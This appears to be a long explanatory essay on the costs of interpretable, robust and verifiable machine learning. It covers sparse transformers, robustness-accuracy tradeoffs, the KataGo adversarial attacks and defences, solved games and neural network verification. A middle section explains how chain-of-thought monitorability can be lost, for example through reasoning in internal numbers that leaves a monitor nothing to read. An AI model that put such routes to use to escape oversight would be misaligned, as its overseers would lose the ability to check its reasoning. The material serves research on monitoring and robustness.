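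Language is harder still, because a system that can discuss law, medicine and history has to store an enormous number of facts. No list of rules short enough for a person to read in a day would replace it. A language model's Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about as well as it does, might be very large and still contain no model that a person could read.

### The cost of resisting small changes

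A buyer may care less about understanding how an image model works than about whether an attacker can fool it. Attackers can often make an ordinary image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that, in one simple setting, making a model resistant to such changes necessarily reduces its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

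In a version of their setting with convenient numbers, a classifier has to decide whether a hidden label is +1 or −1. It receives one strong clue, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also receives 900 weak clues, each a number scattered around 0.1 if the label is +1 and around −0.1 if the label is −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the errors largely cancel in the average of all 900, which has the right sign 99.87% of the time.

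Now an attacker may change every clue by up to 0.2. This is too small to change the sign of the strong clue, but it can move the weak clues from around 0.1 to around −0.1, or the other way, so their average is almost always wrong.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the strong clue | 95% | 95% |
| Use the average of the weak clues | 99.87% | 0.13% |

No cleverer combination of the clues avoids the problem. If p is the reliability of the strong clue and δ is the classifier's ordinary error rate, then

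accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

When p is 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

When an attacker alters an input with the label +1, the strong clue usually still points to +1, but the weak clues point to −1. The same combination occurs without an attacker when the label is −1 and the strong clue is wrong. A classifier can raise its ordinary accuracy above 95% only by outputting −1 in such cases. Each percentage point it gains this way lowers its accuracy under attack by 19 points, because the attacker produces the same combination 19 times as often.

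The proof depends on attacked inputs from one class looking exactly like ordinary inputs from the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images don't overlap in this way. They examined CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Researchers usually let an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. In the closest pair of training images from different classes, at least one value differed by about 54 steps. So in principle a classifier could be both accurate and robust on all these images, and the conflict would come from how people train networks.

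Limited data may also explain the tradeoff. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that training on altered examples can reduce ordinary accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and fully robust solution exists. They also found that additional unlabelled data could improve both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

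These replies weaken the claim that the conflict is unavoidable, but researchers have not made it disappear. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when a chosen set of attacks tries to fool it. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which someone has proved that no allowed change can produce a wrong answer, usually by calculating limits on the network's output. Results up to 2024 for changes of up to 8 steps looked roughly like this:

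| What the designers aimed for on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy against changes of up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy alone | Almost 100% | Close to zero under strong attacks |
| Resistance to known attacks | About 94% | About 74% under attack |
| Proof of resistance | About 55% | About 40% with proof |

The middle row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The last row describes SortNet, a network that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues presented in 2022. Resistance to known attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by about 6 points, while proven resistance lowered it by about 45.

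A better attack could lower the 74% figure, but the 40% figure is a proven minimum that no attack within the limit can reduce. SortNet may also resist attacks on some images for which nobody can prove that it does. The gap between the figures therefore reflects both a real loss of robustness and the difficulty of proving robustness.

Guaranteeing resistance to smaller changes sacrifices less accuracy. When De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) allowed changes of only 2 steps, they reached about 80% ordinary accuracy and 63% certified accuracy. A buyer who wants a guarantee should ask how large a change an attacker could realistically make, because each extra step lowers accuracy considerably.

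Perfect robustness on this benchmark may be impossible even for people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on attacked images levels off at about 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label is no longer right. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between real photographs, which doesn't account for attacks that turn a photograph into something between two classes.

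In exchange for lower accuracy, robust training can make networks somewhat easier to interpret as well as more resistant to attacks. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust networks rely on features that correspond better to what people see in an image, a benefit that these percentages don't include.

### Language models with few connections

A language model consists largely of *weights*, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. An ordinary, or *dense*, model uses almost all its weights, and a single idea may depend on many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models readable by removing most of the connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

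Researchers at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the rest still did the job, and called what remained a *circuit*. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

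The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and a person can follow all of it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. When the quoted text ends, a later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

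The researchers found an exploit by studying a different circuit. Python lists use square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. The small, transparent model kept track of this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and when given one, the model closed only one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability, which are opaque, made the same mistake.

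Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

In their experiments, setting more weights to zero made a model of a given size easier to read but less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both measures, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. People also had to do much of the reading, and each of the three circuits the researchers studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work.

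Gao and colleagues also tried to study a dense model without replacing it, by training a sparse model alongside it with *bridges* that translate between the two models' internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Using bridges would avoid the loss of performance, because customers could keep using the dense model. But the results are preliminary, and someone would have to show that the sparse model had not missed anything important. They suggest studying a narrow set of situations, such as those that involve deception, and using the results in a safety case.

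Later work examined the nonzero weights individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of them, far more than in a dense model. It also counts the zero weights as trivially explained. When 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, almost the whole model counts as explained for that reason alone, so the result for the nonzero weights is more informative. But a nonzero weight can have different roles in different circuits, so an explanation of its role in one task may be incomplete.

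### Reasoning that people can follow

Reading what a language model writes takes much less computing power than reading its weights. OpenAI's monitoring adds only about 20% to the computing power a model needs, while sparse models multiply it by at least 100. But the written reasoning has to be clear enough to check, and ensuring this can involve a further trade-off.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made an early measurement of this tradeoff in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained language models to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, people found the solutions harder to check. They then rewarded solutions that were correct and also convinced a small verifier, while another model tried to convince the verifier of wrong solutions. People could now judge the solutions more accurately, but the model gained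 less accuracy than it did when only correctness was rewarded. The team called this difference a *legibility tax*.

Today's models solve school mathematics problems easily, so the size of that loss is mostly of historical interest. A developer might also avoid the loss by having one model find a solution and another rewrite it clearly. The rewritten version doesn't have to describe how the first model found the answer, because in mathematics a reader can check the argument itself.

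The origin of the reasoning matters much more if people want to know why an AI agent is about to delete a file. They need its chain of thought to be *monitorable*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says this requires the incriminating part of the reasoning to appear in a form that a monitor can read whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that needs reasoning. This definition leaves out harmful actions that need no reasoning. It also doesn't cover a model that plans a safe answer and then gives a harmful one, so developers need separate tests for that.

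In December 2025, OpenAI researchers found that models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get the same ability in a model that is easier to monitor. The smaller model would need more computing power in total. The researchers measured this increase, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*.

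Suppose a large model needs 500 words of reasoning to solve a problem, and a smaller model that costs one-third as much per word needs 3,000. The smaller model uses six times as many words, so each answer costs twice as much. The customer loses no accuracy but pays more and probably waits longer.

Developers may also have to give up some training methods. If they follow OpenAI's advice and don't use the chain of thought to compute rewards, they lose a possible way to reduce cheating.

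*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways a model's reasoning can lose monitorability. The reasoning may accidentally reach the program that assigns rewards. Even if it doesn't, the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for the answer can change how it reasons. Badly specified rewards can have a similar effect. Designers might also let a model reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave a monitor with nothing to read. If that made models more capable, a developer who insisted on words would give up the improvement.

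Unlike a proof, monitorability can be lost. A developer may accept slower answers and avoid risky rewards to keep a model monitorable, then find that the next model is harder to monitor. OpenAI finds its more capable models harder to monitor, so the tax measured in 2025 may underestimate the tax for the models that most need monitoring.

### The costs compared

The measurements use different units, so nobody can add them up into a single price of trust. They do show where the cost has been small and where it has been large:

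| Setting | What people gained | What they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths, GA2M | Doctors could find and correct the asthma error | Nothing measurable against two opaque methods |
| Serious pneumonia outcomes, readable rules | Rules that doctors could check | 0.012 of AUC, which may be chance |
| Return to hospital within 30 days, GA2M | Readable reasons for each prediction | 0.0002 of AUC; the full model is too long to check easily |
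| Arrests in Broward County | Three public rules in place of a secret formula | No clear loss of accuracy |
| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks | About 74% accuracy under attack | About 6 points of ordinary accuracy |
| CIFAR-10, built for proof | About 40% certified accuracy | About 45 points of ordinary accuracy |
| Small language models of Python code | Circuits one-sixteenth the size | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
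| School mathematics, 2024 | Solutions that people could check more easily | Part of the accuracy gained in training |
| Reasoning models, 2025 | Easier monitoring at the same level of ability | More computing power for each answer |

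## Strong game players and the simple strategies that beat them

Developers could avoid many of these drawbacks if exploits disappeared simply because systems became stronger. Games are a good way to test whether this happens. The rules define exactly what an opponent may do, every game has a clear result, and programs already play some games far better than people.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public.

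### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move, called the *policy*, and an estimate of the chance of winning, called the *value*. Before it moves, KataGo looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each *visit* in this search follows a line of promising moves from the current position and adds one new position at the end, which the network evaluates. At each of KataGo's own turns along the line, the search follows the move with the highest total of

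average value + α × policy × √N/(1 + n)

Here n is the number of visits to the move so far, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search uses a matching rule to look for moves that are bad for KataGo.

Suppose α is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average value of 0.60, a policy of 0.5 and 80 visits scores about 0.66. Another move has a lower value (0.55) and a lower policy (0.1), but it scores 0.75 because it has had only four visits, so the search tries it next. A move with a value of 0.40, a policy of 0.001 and one visit scores about 0.41, so the search won't try it again for a long time. KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

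The search corrects many of the network's mistakes. But the network both suggests the moves and evaluates the positions, so if it misjudges a whole type of position, the search may not reveal the danger until it reaches the loss itself.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training moves its policy towards the moves its search preferred, and its value estimates towards the actual results. The version Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. They estimate that it played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when its search used more than 128 visits per move.

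There was some reason to expect such a program to be hard to exploit. Idealised forms of self-play lead to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Real self-play can instead cycle through strategies that each beat the last, as in rock-paper-scissors. But *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* argued that these cycles become less important as players improve.

### Training an adversary

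Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could no longer learn, and trained a much smaller network to beat it. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary's training differed from ordinary self-play in two ways. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play normal Go. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore choose a move that would be terrible against a good human player if KataGo would respond badly to it.

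An adversary that starts with random moves would lose every game against a strong KataGo and learn little, so it first trained against older, weaker versions. Whenever it won often enough, it faced a newer version or one that searched more.

The first adversary to succeed won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. Most human players would treat those stones as lost, but under the computer rules KataGo used, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. When both players passed, the adversary won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move.

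The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program, but the rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, where the rule kept KataGo from passing.

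### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group, so its own stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has plenty of time to escape. In one game the researchers analysed, it could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, counting both players' moves. Their Go expert thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a way out. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

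The researchers tested the attack against the original KataGo as well, without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but 10 million visits take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. More search also favored slower traps, where the fatal mistake comes several moves before the capture. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

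The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs can beat the adversary. A beginner on the research team did so, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server the adversary had a novice's rank. The adversary must therefore be beating KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, not through general skill at Go.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People could adapt the attack much better than the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone.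 Other players have since used the attack against several more top programs.

An attacker may therefore be able to beat a private system without having a copy of it, by finding an exploit in a similar public system and trying it on the private one. Keeping a system's weights secret gives less protection if its weaknesses come from a common training method.

The attack is simple to describe, but finding it took a lot of computation. Training took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work by a single V100 graphics processor). That was about 14% of the computation the researchers estimated was used to train KataGo, although a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

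### Three attempts at a repair

The same research group then tried to make Go programs robust. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, first had to decide what would count as success, since perfect play in Go is out of reach. They proposed three definitions:

- *Human robustness* means that no opponent can lead the program into a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid.
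- *Training-compute robustness* is the least computing power anyone needs to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games.
- *Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve when it searches more at each move.

In a hypothetical test of human robustness, an observer who knows where the program will go wrong lets a person take over for those moves. The program fails if the person can consistently save the game without being told about the trap.

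#### Training on known positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

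Tseng and colleagues attacked a version of KataGo from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. Training the adversary further raised its win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, with a win rate of 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

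They also found another exploit, which they called the *gift attack*. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. But Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary arranges the game so that this rule blocks the recapture. This saves a group that the adversary would otherwise have lost. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even received a list of the moves the rule prohibited. The adversary still won 91% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is already better than any human, although it did much worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

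Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Against the version from May 2024, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the new cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that built a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Training it from an existing adversary took another 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training.

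#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on a fixed set of positions might leave too many variations uncovered, so Tseng and colleagues also tried *iterated adversarial training*. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would keep its ordinary skill.

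After nine rounds, the final victim usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained after the defence had ended, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had used 26% as much computing power as the victim. It still built a ring, with a small diamond-shaped group inside. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the others, but what KataGo learned about one ring did not reliably carry over to the next.

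Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the victim's computing power. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds provided some protection.

Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to withstand attacks the researchers already had took 282 GPU-days. Finding different attacks to train it against took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much.

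The repaired program had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Perfect play would do well against both ordinary opponents and adversaries, so this weakness can't come from an unavoidable conflict like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for their image classifier. It came from the way the researchers trained the program, but a developer who used the same training would still have to accept weaker play.

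#### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Such a network might learn a rule for judging groups that works locally but fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits a move, the program reached the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

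The original adversary, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause of the weakness. Self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that always plays an equally strong copy of itself may seldom meet an opponent who builds such positions. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite a program that combined both kinds of network and was more robust than a similar convolutional one, but still vulnerable.

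This table shows the results at the highest search levels tested, against the cyclic adversary trained for each program:

| Program | Adversary's total training, compared with the program's | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, 2022 | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, known positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, known positions, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
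| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The first share is 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The last share is so large because the transformer had trained only briefly and most of its adversary's training came from the original attack. The adversary's additional training took 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's 563.

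The two KataGo defences made attacks less reliable and increased the compute they required. But none of the programs was human-robust, since an amateur could have avoided all of these traps. Extra search also helped less than it should have. Each program needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits.

Greater strength did remove some crude weaknesses. Playing without search, an older KataGo lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. The same opponent did far worse against the 2022 version. But as the vision transformer trained and got better at Go, it became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary. So did a convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison.

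The researchers also suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that developers can train on many more of them, or training a population of different players. Another suggestion is to let a program keep learning while an attacker tries to exploit it. All these attacks relied on a victim that had stopped learning, so this would take away a real advantage, although a program that learns from its opponents might also learn something bad from them.

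### Why a learned opponent gives only a lower bound

To measure how exploitable a fixed strategy is, researchers would need its *best response*, the opponent that gains the most against it, but nobody can compute this in Go. They instead train an adversary and count its wins. The best response must do at least as well as that adversary, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability.

If the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player wins half its games against another perfect player. The original adversary won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the best response would gain at least 47.3 percentage points over that 50%. Since no opponent could gain more than 50 points, this lower bound is at most 2.7 points below the best response's true gain.

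The 42% win rate after nine rounds gives no useful bound, because a copy of the victim would win 50%. At 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo's 66% win rate gives a higher bound than the trained adversary's 59%. The low-skilled adversary is still more worrying, because a program as strong as the victim should almost never lose to such a weak player. Exploitability doesn't account for the opponent's skill, which is one reason Tseng and colleagues wanted other definitions.

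Testing against a weak adversary can also make a program look safer than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries made little progress against programs that used as few as 16 visits. The last adversary beat all of those programs, even at 4,096 visits, so a developer who stopped at the earlier results might have wrongly thought the defence had worked. Similarly, the December 2023 KataGo lost 27% of games at 65,536 visits to the adversary trained against it, but 35% to one that Tseng and colleagues later trained against a different version.

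The adversary's training is also hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. If the researchers had stopped a little earlier, they would have reported a much lower win rate against the same KataGo.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar attack by Timbers and colleagues, whose learned best response won 65% of games against a copy of the Go program AlphaZero at 800 visits. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a faster method that needs no training and searches for situations in which programs that play with or against others fail. It can find weaknesses that a single trained opponent would miss, but if either method found none, that wouldn't prove that none exist.

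### Games with a proven limit

Some games are small enough for researchers to prove how well any opponent could do. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that checkers ends in a draw if both players play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and they had run dozens of computers on the problem almost continuously since 1989.

The team first calculated the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions, by working backwards from finished games. A player can win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and loses if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. The team then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions whose results they already knew.

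To prove that one player can draw, the team had to consider all the opponent's moves but only one good reply to each, so they didn't have to examine every possible game. If each player always has eight legal moves, there are 8^20, or about 10^18, possible sequences of twenty turns, ten by each player. A proof for one player needs only 8^10 of them, about a billion. The team needed one such proof for each player.

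A program that follows the proof can't lose from the normal starting position, whatever its opponent does. The guarantee doesn't cover every position someone might set up on a board, and the program may not beat weak players as often as possible.

Poker is harder to solve this way because players can't see each other's cards. A player who always bets with good cards and never with bad ones reveals which they have, so a good strategy has to be partly random. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling et al., 2015) presents a nearly unexploitable strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

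They used a form of *counterfactual regret minimisation*, in which a program plays against itself and keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. If the program plays scissors in rock-paper-scissors and loses to rock, then rock would have scored one point more and paper two points more, so in the next round it plays rock with probability one-third and paper with probability two-thirds. Over many rounds its choices keep changing, but its average strategy approaches equal use of all three moves. The same method works in poker, with separate totals for each combination of visible cards, hidden cards and earlier bets.

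Bowling and colleagues ran their version on 4,800 processor cores for more than two months. They then computed the exact best response to the resulting strategy and found that it could win less than one-thousandth of a *big blind* (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) per hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 60 million hands. Luck would still typically shift their average result by about 0.0006 big blinds per hand, so they couldn't be confident that they had any advantage.

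This guarantee allows a tiny loss, while the one for checkers allows none, but both cover every possible opponent. In both games the researchers had to calculate the limit on losses rather than infer it from the program's victories.

The results were very different for *no-limit* hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet. The game is far too large for the same calculation, so programs solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested how exploitable this simplification made the programs in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017).

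They used a method called *local best response*, which works out the cards the program is likely to hold from its strategy and its bets so far. The method then chooses the action that would earn the most if neither player raised again after the program's response. This planning is crude, since real players do raise again, but the method wins its money through legal play, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

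Leading competition programs lost more than three big blinds per hand to this method, about four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. A player who always folds loses only the compulsory bets, which alternate between one big blind and half of one, an average of 0.75 per hand. The programs had still done well against other programs, which did not search for the same mistakes.

Lisý and Bowling's method relies on facts about poker, so it can't simply replace a trained adversary in Go. The methods used to build strong poker programs may be more useful. Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest training methods that aim for an equilibrium, and they note that one has worked in Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. Even if such a method produced a strong Go program, someone would still have to test how close the program was to an equilibrium,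 and on a board that large the test would again give only a lower bound on its distance from equilibrium.

### How far the lesson carries

Go seems like one of the easier settings in which to build a robust system. Programs play it far better than people and already train by trying to beat an opponent, who can make only a limited number of moves. If developers can't remove a known weakness in Go programs, they should not expect good average performance to remove weaknesses in more complicated settings.

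However, Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The attackers also had ideal conditions, because they could play an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked and control half the moves in every game. It would be harder to attack a system that limited how often people could use it or that changed regularly. A rare failure like KataGo's also matters less where nobody is trying to cause it, as with Hinton's surgical patients.

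Similar cycles of attack and repair have occurred outside games. *Position* (2025), a paper on neural network security, describes how developers trained networks to resist attacks that changed an input in a single step. Attackers then used several steps, developers found a defence, and attackers broke that too. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training an attacker and a defender together made attacks succeed much less often, but some still worked.

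## Proving that a network has no bad input

In checkers and limit poker, researchers could calculate a bound on the worst case. They can do something similar for some trained networks, where the worst case is a single input instead of a whole strategy. They choose a range of inputs and a specification for the output, then try to prove that the network's output meets the specification for every input in the range.

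A program that attempts such proofs is a *network verifier*. It is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it confirms every true property. Soundness alone is easy, since a verifier that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a function called *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Given a range for each input, the verifier can calculate a range for the neuron's output.

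Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest possible difference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]. If the specification requires an output below 1.2, these two subtractions prove that all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges satisfy it. The verifier passes the output range to the next layer and repeats the process until it reaches the network's output.

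These bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so the method is sound. They become too wide because the method does not track how numbers depend on each other. For example, x₁ − x₁ is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x₁ as unrelated and gives the range [−0.2, 0.2].

The error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose one layer calculates the sum and difference of two numbers, and the next layer recovers the numbers by adding and subtracting those results and halving them. The numbers are unchanged, but their calculated ranges are twice as wide. After ten such pairs of layers, the ranges are 1,024 times too wide, and a verifier might be unable to rule out an output that the network could never produce.

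Designers can train a network to keep its bounds tight, but this training is one reason image classifiers built to be verified tend to be less accurate.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can also get tighter bounds by dividing the problem. Consider a small network with one input v, between −1 and 1, and this output:

ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v)

The output is the distance of v from zero, so it never exceeds 1. But each ReLU on its own can be anything from 0 to 1, so interval bounds allow a total of 2. If the specification sets a limit of 1.5, the network meets it, but interval bounds can't prove that it does.

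The verifier can split the range at zero. When v is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always 0, so the output is at most 1. When v is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is always 0, and the output is again at most 1. The output therefore stays within the limit across the whole range.

This method is called *branch and bound*. The verifier calculates bounds, discards any part of the problem where they prove that the specification holds, and splits the remaining parts again. It may also find an input that breaks the specification, which anyone can confirm by running the network. After enough splits, every ReLU in a given part is either always on or always off. The network is then linear in that part, so standard methods can find its exact limits. Branch and bound is therefore complete if the verifier has unlimited time.

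A network with n ReLUs may need 2^n parts, but better bounds reduce the number of splits. In the example, ReLU(v) is never above the straight line (v + 1)/2, and ReLU(−v) is never above (1 − v)/2. When the verifier adds these two lines, v cancels out and leaves an upper bound of exactly 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split at all.

### The aircraft networks

The best-known networks analyzed this way came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, they explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, then scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of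 conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right.

Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that simulations couldn't show that a network never gives faulty advice, because its inputs vary continuously. They built a verifier that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise, and they checked ten properties. These were some of the results:

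| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
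| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The last result exposed a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the original table's. The developers had seen signs of the problem in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, so the specification was too strict.

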